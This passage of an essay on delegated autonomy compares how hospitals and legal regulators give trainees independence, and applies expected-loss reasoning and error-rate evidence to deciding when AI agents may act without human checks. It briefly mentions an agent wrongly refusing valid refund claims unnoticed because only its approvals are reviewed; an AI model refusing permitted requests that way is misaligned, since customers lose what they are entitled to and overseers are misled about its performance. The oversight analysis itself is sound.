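den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, offers a compromise. If a patient has the authority to decide, her decision counts whatever it is, so nobody can give her the authority to say yes without the authority to say no. But the danger of one option can still raise the standard for making the choice at all. A patient who may choose between three treatments doesn't automatically get to choose between four if the fourth is much more dangerous.

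Another 12 publications in Berens and Kim's review argue for keeping the standard fixed but requiring stronger evidence that the patient meets it when the risk is high. *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) defends a version of this view, based on the usual assumption that patients have capacity and the idea of what a reasonable person would do. This version lets doctors consider risk without saying that a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it.

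### From patients to agents

Most objections to a variable standard for patients are about paternalism. A doctor who disagrees with a patient could keep raising the standard until she fails it, taking away her right to decide about her own body. Delegated autonomy involves no such right, so this objection doesn't apply to it. But the standard could still be applied arbitrarily, since a manager who dislikes a trainee could call all of her work high-risk. Setting the thresholds before anyone knows who will do the work makes this harder to do.

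Wicclair's puzzle largely disappears in delegated work. Suppose an agent tells people who phone a hospital either to come in or to stay at home, and 0.5% of each kind of advice is wrong. Bringing someone in unnecessarily costs $500, while wrongly leaving someone at home costs $50,000. If a check costs $5, as before, the agent should tell people to come in without asking anyone, but a nurse should check before it tells anyone to stay at home. This is coherent even though the agent is equally reliable in both cases, because the hospital still has authority over the whole choice and can let the agent take one option alone while keeping control of the other.

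But an option should go unchecked only if it is as safe as people think. A company that reviews only the refunds its agent approves may not find out that the agent is refusing valid claims.

The proposal to keep the standard fixed and demand only stronger evidence doesn't work as well for agents. An agent known for certain to be wrong 0.5% of the time should act alone when a mistake costs $500 but not when it costs $50,000, and no further evidence about its error rate would change that. Higher stakes can also require better evidence. If the agent's error rate is known only to be between 0.2% and 1%, then under maxmin, it can act alone when a mistake costs $500 but not when it costs $1,000, where the threshold is 0.625%. Evidence that narrowed the range to between 0.4% and 0.6% would be enough to let it act alone in both cases.

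Wicclair also suggested that risky decisions seem to require more competence because they are often more complex. For agents, complexity and risk should be assessed separately. An agent makes more errors when a task is complicated, but fewer errors are acceptable when the task is dangerous. Deleting a database, for example, takes a single command and can be very easy to do correctly, but it can still need a check.

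Lawlor's man with the cake also has a counterpart in delegated work. If a mistake costs only $5, the expected-loss rule may let even an agent that is always wrong act alone, because checking its work would cost more than the mistakes do. Permission to act alone on small tasks is therefore no evidence of competence, and an agent that has had it for years shouldn't get larger tasks on that basis unless somebody has checked the results of the small ones.

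## How medicine gives trainees independence

Hospitals, at least officially, base trainees' independence on their competence. Trainees begin by watching, then work with a senior doctor beside them, and do more alone as they improve. Medical educators use the term *entrustment* for a supervisor's decision to let a trainee do a task with less supervision.

In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch professor of medical education, proposed dividing a doctor's work into *entrustable professional activities*. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* describes these as units of clinical work that a qualified person can do alone and that others can observe and measure. Examples include performing a caesarean section and breaking bad news. Ten Cate was responding to critics who worried about assessing trainees on separate competencies, such as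 communication or teamwork, because a good doctor is more than the sum of those parts.

Dutch training in obstetrics and gynaecology now uses 74 of these activities. The American Board of Surgery introduced its own set for general surgery in July 2023, ahead of requirements for trainees seeking certification in 2028.

### One operation through the levels

In the first year of the American system, surgical programmes assessed trainees on gallbladder disease more often than on any other activity, according to *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025). Surgeons usually remove a gallbladder through small cuts, using a camera. They have to clip and cut the duct that joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct without damaging the main duct.

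After the operation, the supervisor rates the trainee. In the American Board of Surgery's *ABS GS EPA Speakers Bureau Grand Rounds* (2024), the question begins "If faced with this problem in the future", and the supervisor predicts how much supervision the trainee would need. A form with answers like "I had to perform the procedure" instead records what happened that day.

At the lowest level, *limited participation*, the trainee knows about as much as a new medical graduate, so the surgeon operates and explains. At *direct supervision*, the American Board of Surgery expects the trainee to know the steps of the operation but to need direction to perform them, and to miss the finer points of even a basic case. At *indirect supervision*, the surgeon can stop directing her through an ordinary gallbladder removal but has to remain available. A trainee who is *practice ready* could do the operation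 as a qualified surgeon would. Some versions of the scale have a fifth level for trainees who can teach others.

Supervisors rate her separately on what she does before, during and after the operation. She might need only indirect supervision when deciding whether a patient needs surgery, but direct supervision in the operating theatre. The activity covers gallstones and inflamed gallbladders, but not an unexpected cancer or a damaged bile duct, which may need a specialist. So even a trainee whom everyone trusts to remove gallbladders should call for help if she makes the most feared mistake, damaging the bile duct.

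*The Path to Independence* (Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues, 2026) analysed national ratings of 9,966 surgical trainees. By the third year of training, just over half of those rated more than once on gallbladder operations had an average rating of indirect supervision or better. Most trainees reached that point in their second year for soft-tissue infections, but not until their fourth for groin hernias and colon surgery.

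Other specialties define the levels differently. The scale in *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* has a level at which the trainee may need to discuss "only selected complex cases" with a supervisor. A trainee at that level is allowed to perform the whole activity, but whether anyone checks her work depends partly on how difficult the case is.

### Decisions on the spot and formal decisions

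A surgeon who leaves the theatre while a trainee closes the wound is making an on-the-spot decision about one trainee and one patient. A formal decision gives the trainee lasting permission to do an activity with less supervision. Jonker, Klasen and colleagues (2024), in *Entrustment with health care tasks*, say a team should make this formal decision, using adequate assessment data. According to the American Board of Surgery's *EPA Worksheet for Clinical Competency Committees*, a committee in American surgery looks at the trainee's ratings from the past six months, including how many there are and how many different senior doctors gave them.

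The committee knows the trainee's record but not who her next patient will be, so its formal decisions depend mostly on her competence. The supervisor on the ward can see the patient, so on-the-spot decisions can also take account of how much a mistake would harm them.

*Formal Versus Informal Judgments* (2018) surveyed 54 programme directors and interviewed 12 senior doctors in Dutch obstetrics, which had used formal entrustment for about ten years. All but one of the directors liked the system, but the interviewees still relied mainly on informal judgement to decide who could work independently. They could withdraw informal permission at any moment, whereas formal permission felt permanent. One said that some trainees had formal permission, but colleagues still thought, "I do not trust this resident to be completely responsible for my patient."

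Conversely, a trainee might work independently before anyone has recorded permission. Formal permission in these Dutch hospitals therefore doesn't guarantee independence, nor does it set a limit like the one Zhang and Zhang propose for AI agents. This flexibility lets a supervisor respond to a sick patient or a tired trainee, but it can leave trainees unsure what they may do.

### What supervisors weigh

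*Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training* (ten Cate, Hart and colleagues, 2016) sorts the influences on these decisions into five groups. Most of the groups correspond to part of the expected-loss rule.

| Group | Examples | How it bears on expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee | Skill, honesty, willingness to ask for help | Changes the error rate and the chance that someone finds out about a mistake in time |
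| Task | Complexity, urgency | Complexity raises the error rate, and urgency makes it costly to wait for a check |
| Situation | Time of day, whether help is nearby | Changes how quickly someone could step in, and so how much harm a mistake does |
| Relationship | How long the two have worked together | Changes how well the supervisor can estimate the trainee's error rate |
| Supervisor | General willingness to trust, past bad experiences | Changes how much risk the supervisor accepts |

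The supervisor's character is the hardest of these factors to justify. A trainee is no more dangerous when the consultant on duty is nervous, although an experienced consultant may have good reasons to be nervous.

*Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory* combines these influences in a model from research on trust at work. The supervisor first decides how far to trust the trainee, based on the trainee's ability, integrity and good intentions. The supervisor then weighs that trust against the perceived risk of this task with this patient, and steps back only if the trust is at least as great as the risk. A supervisor may therefore watch a trainee more closely with a riskier patient without trusting her any less.

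Deciding how much independence to give a trainee resembles comparing an agent's error rate with a maximum acceptable rate, which falls as the possible loss rises. Doctors make this decision without numbers, so two supervisors can agree about both the trainee and the patient and still decide differently.

Supervisors also look for more than technical skill. Ten Cate and Chen (2020), in *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, analysed 13 publications from ten studies of how supervisors decide whom to trust, and found five qualities:

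- *Agency* is taking the initiative, for example by proposing a treatment plan or checking on a patient without being told to.
- *Reliability* is being conscientious and predictable, and finishing what one has agreed to do.
- *Integrity* is telling the truth and putting the patient's interests first.
- *Capability* is having the knowledge and skill for the task, including when circumstances change. In the terms used here, this is closer to competence.
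- *Humility* is recognising one's limits, asking for help and learning from criticism.

Four of the five build on a study by Tara Kennedy and colleagues (2008), who observed clinical teams and interviewed supervisors. They found that supervisors' trust in a trainee depended on the trainee's knowledge and skill, awareness of their limits, conscientiousness and truthfulness. One doctor said they trusted a trainee because "when he doesn't know, he comes and asks me for help".

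A trainee who knows when to ask for help directs the supervisor's attention to the cases that need it, as the AI agent did when it marked its doubtful actions. But she also has to be willing to ask. Ten Cate and Chen note that trainees may stay silent because they don't want to bother a senior doctor or are ashamed of not coping.

Truthfulness matters because a supervisor who wasn't in the room often learns what happened from the trainee. If the trainee hides a mistake, nobody can correct it, and the supervisor will overestimate her when deciding what she may do next. Integrity is also evidence about a trainee's aims, so medicine already deals with one of the worries behind the third view. Medicine has an advantage here, because supervisors may work alongside a trainee for years.

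These studies mostly record what supervisors say they value. Directors in the Dutch survey picked the three most important factors from a list of seven: 81% chose colleagues' experience with the trainee, 59% the number of workplace assessments, and only 19% the trainee's non-technical performance. Colleagues' opinions may well cover honesty and humility, but the formal system recorded little of either.

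### Whether autonomy follows competence

The best-known evidence on whether more competent trainees get more autonomy comes from a phone app that surgeons use just after an operation. The supervising surgeon rates the trainee's performance on a five-step scale and records how much help the trainee had as "show and tell", "active help", "passive help" or "supervision only". Researchers usually count the last two as "meaningful autonomy". This is a weaker sense of autonomy than the one used here, because the surgeon is still supervising and can step in.

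*Readiness of US general surgery residents for independent practice* (George, Bohnen, Williams et al., 2017) reports ratings of 536 trainees by 444 surgeons, covering 10,130 operations in 14 programmes. For the core operations of general surgery, surgeons rated 12% of performances by first-year trainees ready for independent practice, rising to 77% in the fifth and final year. Across all operations, the rate of meaningful autonomy rose from 15% to 66%.

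MDedge's *Study identifies gaps in surgical trainees’ readiness* reports that surgeons judged trainees in their last six months of training competent 84% of the time in the five most commonly rated core operations, but limited themselves to supervision in only a third of these operations. These trainees therefore seem to have been ready for more independence than they got, though the gap is much smaller if passive help counts as autonomy.

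A stronger test is whether trainees who perform well get more independence. *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?* (Lazar, Lin and Johnson, 2026) describes a study of cancer surgery in which trainees who were practice ready or better received the lowest level of supervision in less than a quarter of cases. One possible reason is that American law and insurance rules limit what a supervising surgeon may leave to a trainee, however competent the surgeon thinks she is.

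In more specialised operations, by contrast, trainees got meaningful autonomy more often than they were rated competent. Dann, Picart and colleagues (2026), in *SIMPL data, complex procedures*, analysed 1,694 ratings of final-year trainees in 95 programmes, for operations on the upper digestive tract and for weight loss. Surgeons reported meaningful autonomy in 46% of cases and competent performance in 36%.

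| Operation | Competent performance | Meaningful autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeve gastrectomy (removing part of the stomach) | 48.6% | 60.4% |
| Fundoplication (an operation for acid reflux) | 47.4% | 55.3% |
| Hiatal hernia repair | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Gastric bypass | 27.1% | 35.1% |
| Heller myotomy (cutting a tight muscle at the bottom of the gullet) | 17.4% | 26.4% |

In all five operations, trainees had more autonomy than their performance seemed to justify, although this is less worrying when a surgeon is there to help. But surgeons gave trainees more autonomy in the operations that trainees performed better, and the five operations rank in the same order on both measures. Some of this agreement may be artificial, because the same surgeon gave both ratings minutes after the operation. Surgeons also chose whether to use the app, and half of the trainees had no more than two ratings.

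The training programme accounted for about a third of the variation in trainees' autonomy and slightly less of the variation in their competence. Some programmes may train people better, rate them more generously or simply allow them to do more. Case difficulty made no measurable difference to autonomy, which is surprising if surgeons adjust their help to each patient. However, surgeons may have chosen suitable cases for trainees beforehand, which the ratings would not show.

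Autonomy could also follow seniority instead of competence. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability test of a smartphone-based measurement tool*, examined 356,038 ratings from the same app. In the first three years of training, the median trainee had active help and performed at an intermediate level. In the last two, the median trainee had passive help and was practice ready. Both changed in the fourth year, as we would expect if surgeons gave trainees more autonomy when they became more competent, but the figures would look much the same if hospitals simply gave every fourth-year trainee more freedom.

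Gender may also affect how much autonomy trainees get. *Resident Operative Autonomy and Attending Verbal Feedback*, which used ratings from 54 programmes, found that autonomy varied with the gender of the trainee and of the surgeon. But another study, listed in the American Board of Surgery's *GS EPA Annotated Bibliography*, found no difference in the entrustment levels senior surgeons gave men and women.

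Formal decisions don't match competence perfectly either. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 3,504 formal decisions about 292 trainees in ear, nose and throat surgery in Taiwan in *Learning Analytics of a National Entrustable Professional Activities Platform*. Committees gave trainees the level of independence expected for their year in 73% of cases, and the shortfall was greatest in the senior years. The odds of reaching the expected level were 59% lower where committees reviewed trainees less often. This suggests that some trainees already had the skill for more independence and were waiting for a committee to grant it, but it doesn't prove it, because weaker programmes might also hold fewer reviews.

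In intensive care, trainees sometimes have autonomy that nobody decided to give them. Conroy, McCallister and Gustin (2024), in *Entrustment Decision Making in the Intensive Care Unit*, interviewed ten senior doctors at one American hospital shortly after they had been on duty. Several said that trainees had acted alone because the senior doctor was at a clinic elsewhere or on call from home. One called this autonomy "a little bit artificial". Others relied on a trainee's year of training to decide how much autonomy to give, or trusted a more senior trainee to decide how closely to watch the junior ones. None mentioned formal instruction in making these decisions.

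One doctor in the same interviews described something close to a stakes-only rule. The doctor said that coming in overnight was almost automatic for certain patients, including pregnant women, young people with severe asthma and anyone going onto a machine that does the work of the lungs. The decision depended on the patient's condition, whichever trainee was on duty. The expected-loss rule gives the same answer when a mistake would do enough harm.

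Together, the studies suggest that trainees' autonomy loosely follows their competence, and that the hospital, the trainee's year and the supervisor's timetable also matter. They can't show whether medicine is right to consider competence when granting autonomy, because that would require comparing patient outcomes under different rules.

### What independence teaches

The expected-loss rule treats each action as a separate decision, but what a doctor does in training also affects how well she will treat patients later. A trainee who always has someone beside her may never learn to notice a problem without a hint or decide when to stop. One of the intensive-care doctors recalled a colleague saying that you aren't really learning unless you feel it in the pit of your stomach.

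Suppose a trainee has 100 procedures left before she qualifies, and she makes a mistake in 2% of them. A supervisor would catch 80% of those mistakes. Under the 1.25% error threshold from the earlier example, she should not work alone. But suppose doing these 100 procedures alone would halve her error rate, while supervised practice would leave it unchanged. Once qualified, she will do 1,000 procedures with nobody checking.

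| Uncorrected mistakes | Supervised until she qualifies | Alone for the last 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 procedures in training | 0.4 | 2 |
| First 1,000 after qualifying | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 20.4 | 12 |

Giving the trainee independence adds 1.6 mistakes during her training and prevents ten afterwards. It would prevent more mistakes than it caused even if it lowered her later error rate only from 2% to 1.8%. A calculation that covers only her training leaves out nearly all of the benefit.

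When trainees work alone, supervisors also get better evidence of what they can do. A supervisor who prompts a trainee at every difficult step can't tell what the trainee would have done without the prompts. The doctors Conroy and colleagues interviewed trusted trainees more or less depending on how they had coped with unplanned independence.

Too little independence may also discourage trainees. Cianciolo and Kegg, in *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process* (2013), imagine an orthopaedics trainee on a temporary placement in an emergency department. Her supervisor has regretted trusting trainees from other specialties, so he watches her closely. She improves, but he keeps watching her just as closely. She concludes that nothing she does will change his mind, so she starts doing just enough to get through the placement.

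The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. George and colleagues suggest that a lack of autonomy may be one reason some surgeons finish training unprepared, but better trainees also tend to get more autonomy, so a link between autonomy and readiness doesn't show which causes the other. Finding out would take a trial that gave similar trainees different amounts of independence and then followed their later patients. If supervised practice taught just as much, independence would not prevent the ten mistakes in the example but would still add the 1.6 extra ones.

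There is also a moral objection. The extra mistakes happen to today's patients, and the benefit goes mostly to other people. A man who needs his gallbladder out this afternoon gains nothing from his surgeon being more skilled in ten years. He may not know that a trainee is operating, and he would probably choose the consultant if asked. Adding up mistakes across all patients hides that some of them are taking a risk for the sake of others.

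One reply is that he also benefits from the system, because the consultant he would prefer learned on earlier patients. This is a fair point, but it justifies training doctors this way only if patients share the burden. If wealthy patients can insist on a consultant, trainees will learn mostly on poorer ones, who will get less than their share of the benefit.

Every surgeon has to operate alone for the first time on some patient. If that doesn't happen during training, it happens after she qualifies, perhaps at a small hospital at night with nobody to call. It is safer during training, with a consultant in the next room. Keeping trainees under constant supervision moves the risk to a later patient and may increase it.

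This reply supports independence only when the trainee is nearly ready and help is close. Jonker and colleagues favour entrusting trainees once they have shown they are ready. Supervisors can limit the risk further by choosing straightforward cases and withdrawing help gradually, and a hospital can tell patients who will be operating and let them refuse. None of this would justify letting a beginner operate alone on the grounds that she has the most to learn.

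The training argument also doesn't apply equally to everyone. Suppose two trainees are equally skilled, but one is about to leave surgery for good. Only the one who stays will make up for the extra risk by treating later patients better. The one who is leaving should work alone only if her present competence justifies it.

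## How law gives trainees independence

Legal regulators mostly give trainees independence in a single step, by granting a licence that covers almost any kind of case, whereas hospitals widen it one task at a time. Before they are licensed, legal trainees work under strict limits, which in some places depend heavily on what is at stake.

### Law students with real clients

American states generally let law students represent clients under supervision. Under California Courts' *Rule 9.42. Certified law students* (2025), a student normally qualifies after one full year of law school. She must be in good academic standing and have taken, or be taking, courses in evidence and civil procedure. Further conditions depend on the kind of work she wants to do.

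| The student's activity | What the supervising lawyer must do | Client's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Giving advice or negotiating | Approve the advice or the negotiating plan beforehand, and approve any final deal | No signed form needed |
| Representing the client at a deposition, where witnesses answer questions under oath before trial | Be there in person | Signed form |
| Appearing at a hearing or trial, if the court allows it | Be there in person | Signed form, which the court also receives |
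| Prosecuting a minor offence that carries only a small fine, if the court allows it | Approve in writing and be available to come at once | None, as the client is a government agency |

These differences make sense given when a supervisor could catch a mistake. Bad advice can do as much harm as a bad question to a witness, but the supervisor can correct the advice before the client hears it. Nobody can review a question in court before the student asks it, so the supervisor has to be in the room. The exception is when the worst likely result is that somebody wrongly pays or escapes a small fine.

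Students qualify through time served and coursework, and the activity determines how closely they must be supervised. Supervisors can use their judgment of a student's competence only to restrict the student further. They can refuse to let a weak student appear in court, but can't send an excellent one to a serious trial alone. The rule works like the fixed ceiling that Zhang and Zhang propose for AI agents. The State Bar of California's *Title 3 Programs and Services* also requires supervisors to take personal professional responsibility for everything the student does under the rules, and to read and sign every document the student prepares for a client.

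Courts differ on when a student may appear without a supervisor. One federal court's *Local Rule 11-9* lets a student handle a misdemeanour trial with the supervisor available but not in court, unless the judge wants the supervisor present. A federal misdemeanour can carry up to a year in jail, so the student may be alone in court with much more at stake than California allows.

### Pupillage

Barristers in England and Wales specialise in arguing cases in court. They first train on the job in a *pupillage* of at least 12 months, which the Bar Standards Board's *Part 4* divides into two periods. During the first, which normally lasts six months, a pupil may not accept work from clients, except to attend a hearing and take notes. The supervisor then certifies that the pupil has completed this period satisfactorily, and the regulator issues a provisional certificate. In the second period, the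 pupil can represent clients in court with the training organisation's permission.

A pupil therefore has to complete a set period and satisfy a supervisor. Someone who is ready after three months will usually wait another three, though the regulator can shorten a pupillage for people with relevant experience or approve one of up to 24 months. To qualify fully, the pupil must reach a minimum standard in a published list of competences.

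The stakes of a case have surprisingly little to do with how much independence a trainee gets. The two-period structure doesn't reserve serious cases for qualified barristers, so keeping a pupil away from them is largely up to the people who train her and the solicitors who send her work. The law restricts six kinds of legal work, which the Bar Standards Board lists, including conducting litigation, speaking for a client in court and administering oaths. Anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, so an unqualified adviser who isn't allowed to administer the oath for a witness's written statement may still advise a client to turn down a million-pound settlement.

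Some supervision continues after pupillage. For their first three years, barristers normally have to work where an experienced lawyer, whom the Bar Council calls a "qualified person", is available to guide them.

### A licence from a portfolio

Most American law graduates never have a supervised period like this. They get a full licence if they pass the two-day written bar exam and a character check. Since May 2024, graduates in Oregon have been able to practise under supervision and submit their work instead of taking the exam.

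Trainees need 675 hours of work, eight pieces of legal writing, two meetings with clients, two negotiations and evidence that they understand professional ethics, according to Oregon State Bar's *SPPE Home*. A supervisor can't be a close relative or, without a waiver, have a public disciplinary record. The state's bar examiners grade the portfolio, not the supervisor. Under Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Regulations for Portfolio Submission and Grading* (2025), examiners first practise on sample work so that they apply similar standards, and two of them grade each piece of writing where possible.

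According to the Oregon State Bar, the committee that drafted the rules thought the portfolio was at least as important as the hours. The first year's results seem to bear this out. The required 675 hours take about 17 weeks at 40 hours a week, but the Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Handbook for Provisional Licensees* (2026) reports that in the first year nobody got a licence within seven months of applying, and the average was 11 months. Everyone had worked more than the required hours by the time they finished the other requirements. Some of the delay was administrative, since grading sessions are about three months apart.

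A graduate whose portfolio falls short can submit more work until it meets the standard. By contrast, Oregon State Bar's *Exam Results* (2025) shows that 92 of the 362 people who took the state's exam that July failed and would have had to retake it. The portfolio route therefore gives slower learners more time without lowering the standard, at least if examiners don't become more lenient after repeatedly rejecting the same person's work.

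Other places have relied much more on time spent under supervision. *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* (Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, 2024) describes two such schemes from the pandemic, neither of which had examiners review a portfolio. Utah let graduates of certain law schools skip the bar exam after 360 hours of supervised practice, and the District of Columbia gave some graduates a supervised licence that becomes unrestricted after three years.

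None of these routes adjusts the licence to the difficulty of the cases a trainee worked on. For example, an Oregon graduate whose portfolio consists of leases and wills gets the same licence as one who worked on murder trials.

### After the licence

A newly licensed lawyer may take almost any case, however much harm a mistake would do. The expected-loss rule would instead let her handle small cases alone before large ones.

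A duty of competence is supposed to fill this gap. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to bring the knowledge, skill and preparation that a case reasonably needs. According to the official comments, a new lawyer can be as competent as an experienced one, and the preparation required depends partly on what is at stake. In England and Wales, barristers must refuse cases for which they lack the competence or experience.

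In both systems, lawyers are usually the first to judge whether they are competent to take a case, and they may need the fee. A court may review the case later, but it looks at what the lawyer did rather than whether the lawyer was qualified. In *United States v. Cronic* (1984), a man charged with a $9.4 million fraud had a young property lawyer who had never tried a case before a jury. The government had investigated for more than four years, and the lawyer had 25 days to prepare. The Supreme Court held that these facts did not by themselves make the trial unfair, and that the defendant had to point to particular mistakes his lawyer had made.

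Death penalty cases are the clearest exception in the United States. In 1989, American Bar Association guidelines recommended that the lead defence lawyer at trial have five years' experience of criminal defence, have led nine serious jury trials, and have worked on at least one earlier case in which prosecutors sought a death sentence. The 2003 edition dropped these minimums, on the grounds that they were not enough to show ability, and asked for specialised training and proven skill instead. It also called for a team of at least two lawyers, an investigator and a specialist in the defendant's background.

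The guidelines aren't binding by themselves, and federal law still uses years of experience as a standard. When a court appoints lawyers for a federal death penalty trial, at least one should normally have been admitted to practice in that court for five years and have three years' experience trying serious crimes there. Defendants who can afford their own lawyer may choose someone with less experience.

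The Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales grades the outside advocates it hires from level 1 to level 4. It gives the most serious cases to advocates at the higher levels and keeps specialist panels for cases such as rape and terrorism. Advocates move up by showing evidence of their past work. This system is close to the sliding threshold that supporters of the competence view recommend.

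Defence barristers don't need a grade, even for a murder trial, where the prosecutor often does. Regulators planned to grade all criminal advocates on four levels, with trial judges assessing them. Barristers objected, among other things, that an advocate might be less willing to stand up to a judge who was grading her. The UK Supreme Court upheld the scheme in 2015, but the regulators later abandoned it.

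### Does the exam measure competence?

Since American law puts so much weight on one exam, it matters whether the exam can tell competent lawyers from incompetent ones. The evidence is mixed, though *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (Washington State Bar News, 2026), which explains a portfolio route in Washington, argues that the exam can't.

Some researchers have compared bar exam results with later discipline. Jeffrey Kinsler (2017) studied 7,256 lawyers in Tennessee and found that those who passed the exam on their second attempt faced discipline at twice the rate of those who passed on their first. Robert Anderson and Derek Muller (2019) concluded that lowering California's pass mark would noticeably increase discipline there.

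But discipline is a poor measure of competence. Only about 0.25% of American lawyers were disciplined in 2019. A lawyer with twice that risk every year would still have about an 86% chance of never being disciplined in a 30-year career. Many cases also concern failings the exam doesn't test, such as ignoring clients. Lawyers who work alone or in small firms account for most cases. If people who struggle with the exam end up in these jobs more often, that could explain part of the link.

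The other approach is to ask people who have seen the lawyers work. In the Nevada study, which Nevada Lawyer (2023) summarised, researchers contacted all 1,414 lawyers who had taken the state's exam between 2014 and early 2020 and been admitted. The 524 who took part named supervisors, fellow lawyers and a judge, who rated them on 26 skills using a five-point scale.

Supervisors rated lawyers who had passed the exam on their first attempt about 0.25 points higher than those who hadn't. Judges rated them about 0.3 points higher, although that difference could have been chance, and fellow lawyers rated the two groups almost the same. An exam score one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average candidate and one who outscores five in six others, was associated with ratings 0.2 points higher from judges, 0.1 points higher from supervisors and no higher from fellow lawyers.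 The researchers considered these effects too small to matter in practice. Nevada Lawyer concluded that the state had been wrong to rely on the exam, and UC Law SF, a law school whose researchers worked on the study, credits the study with prompting reform.

I would be wary of going quite that far.

Nearly all the ratings fell between three and five, so 0.2 points is a tenth of the range judges used. Exam results explained at most 12% of the variation in ratings, a correlation of about 0.35. We can infer little about any one lawyer from a correlation that size, but it could matter across thousands. The lawyers also chose who would rate them.

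A bigger problem is that everyone in the study had eventually passed. A driving test might fail to predict which licensed drivers will crash, yet still prevent people who can't steer from getting a license. The researchers partly addressed this by examining the 84 participants who had failed the first time, about half of whom received average or better ratings. But those lawyers had since passed, perhaps after learning what they had been missing. People who never passed have no clients, so nobody can rate their work as lawyers.

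Critics have other complaints about the exam. Drawing on 50 focus groups, Merritt and her co-authors list 12 abilities that new lawyers need and report that current exams test fewer than half. Written questions can't test whether someone can calm a frightened client or manage a caseload. In 2021, 85% of white candidates passed at the first attempt, compared with 61% of Black candidates. Preparing for and taking the exam can cost $2,000 to $10,000, not counting weeks of lost income. If candidates who can't afford that time off work fail more often, the exam partly measures wealth.

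Defenders of the exam can reply that all candidates answer similar questions, whoever they know. Merritt and colleagues accept that this consistency is a strength. A supervised route requires the trainee to find a job, and a supervisor who likes her, or needs her to stay, has a reason to assess her generously. Oregon's use of independent examiners is a sensible response to this bias, although they see only the work that the graduate chooses to submit.

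Early results don't settle whether supervised practice is a better test. Merritt and colleagues analysed surveys from two temporary programmes in California. In one, people who had narrowly failed the exam under an old pass mark could qualify after 300 supervised hours and a good report from their supervisor. Nearly half of the 1,585 participants in both programmes responded. Of these, 85% had used at least four of six essential skills, such as research and advising clients, and 63% had done some litigation.

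This shows that supervised practice gives people a chance to demonstrate the right skills, but not that supervisors can tell who has them. The researchers say the surveys can't fully establish this. In 2005 New Hampshire founded a programme whose students can qualify through portfolios, and a study found its graduates better prepared to represent clients than lawyers who had taken the exam. But it is an honours programme, so they may have been stronger to begin with. Oregon's numbers were small at first, and Lewis & Clark Law School's *The First Attorneys Licensed Through Oregon’s SPPE Program* describes the first five people to finish.

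An accident in Washington State may eventually provide better evidence. In July 2026, computers failed at a bar exam site in Yakima. Jack Bog's Blog's *Operation Yakima Recovery* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court let applicants who couldn't take the exam join the profession without it if they had never failed one. Those in the few rooms where the computers worked had to wait for their grades as usual. Room assignment presumably had nothing to do with ability, so researchers could compare the later work of first-time applicants from both groups. The group that took the exam may be too small for them to detect anything but a large difference.

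### One gate or many

Medicine also has general licences, which legally allow doctors to do many things they have never practised. But each hospital decides which procedures a doctor may perform there, and before that, supervisors gather years of evidence through entrustment. A large law firm can do something similar by having a partner review a junior's work, but a lawyer who works alone has no such reviewer.

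Law relies more on checks that come after the work is done. A client can sue for negligence, a regulator can take away a lawyer's licence and a convicted defendant can appeal. These checks give lawyers a reason to be careful, but they count as supervision in the sense used here only if they come in time to correct the mistake. They also depend on somebody noticing the mistake. A patient usually knows that an operation went wrong, but a client who loses a case may never learn that a better lawyer would have won it.

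One reason for the difference is that money can often make up for a lost contract dispute but not for a severed bile duct. Another is that court cases have a judge, who may notice a blunder, and an opponent, who is more likely to take advantage of it. These reasons are much weaker when the client faces deportation or a long prison sentence, yet the general licence usually covers those cases too, except when the client faces the death penalty.

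In most American states, someone who passes the bar exam can open a law office as soon as she is admitted, even if she has never represented a client under supervision. A general surgeon has usually operated under supervision for at least five years before she practises on her own.

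## How much evidence shows that an agent is competent

The expected-loss rule needs an error rate, which an organisation can estimate only by watching the agent work. Supporters of the stakes-only view and the competence view disagree most about whether anyone can collect enough evidence to do this. If nobody can, there is little point in saying that competence should count.

### The rule of three

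An agent with a true error rate of *e* has a (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of getting all of *n* independent trials right. After seeing such a record, statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would produce it less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> to 0.05 and solving for *e* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who might conclude that a disaster they had never had would never happen. The rule works well above about 30 trials. For ten trials without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact figure in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) is 25.9%.

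A trainee who has inserted sixty central lines without a complication could still have a true complication rate of nearly 5%, more than twice the published rates of 1.4% and 2.1%. After five insertions without a complication, the true rate could be as high as 45%.

For the refund company, the number of clean trials depends on what a mistake costs. With a $5 check that catches 80% of mistakes, the figures are:

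| Cost of an uncorrected mistake | Threshold error rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 6.25% | 48 | Half a day |
| $500 | 1.25% | 240 | 2.4 days |
| $5,000 | 0.125% | 2,400 | 24 days |
| $50,000 | 0.0125% | 24,000 | 240 days |

The evidence needed grows in proportion to the stakes, which is the best statistical argument for the stakes-only view. When a mistake would be very expensive, the company may never finish collecting the evidence. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and its successor in June, so if a company needed 240 days of trials, its agent could be out of date long before they ended. A surgeon who did 300 operations of one kind a year would need 80 years to reach 24,000.

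Trials alone are an impractical way to show that a system meets the strictest safety limits. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft meets this limit would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aircraft makers therefore have to rely on part analysis and backups as well as testing.

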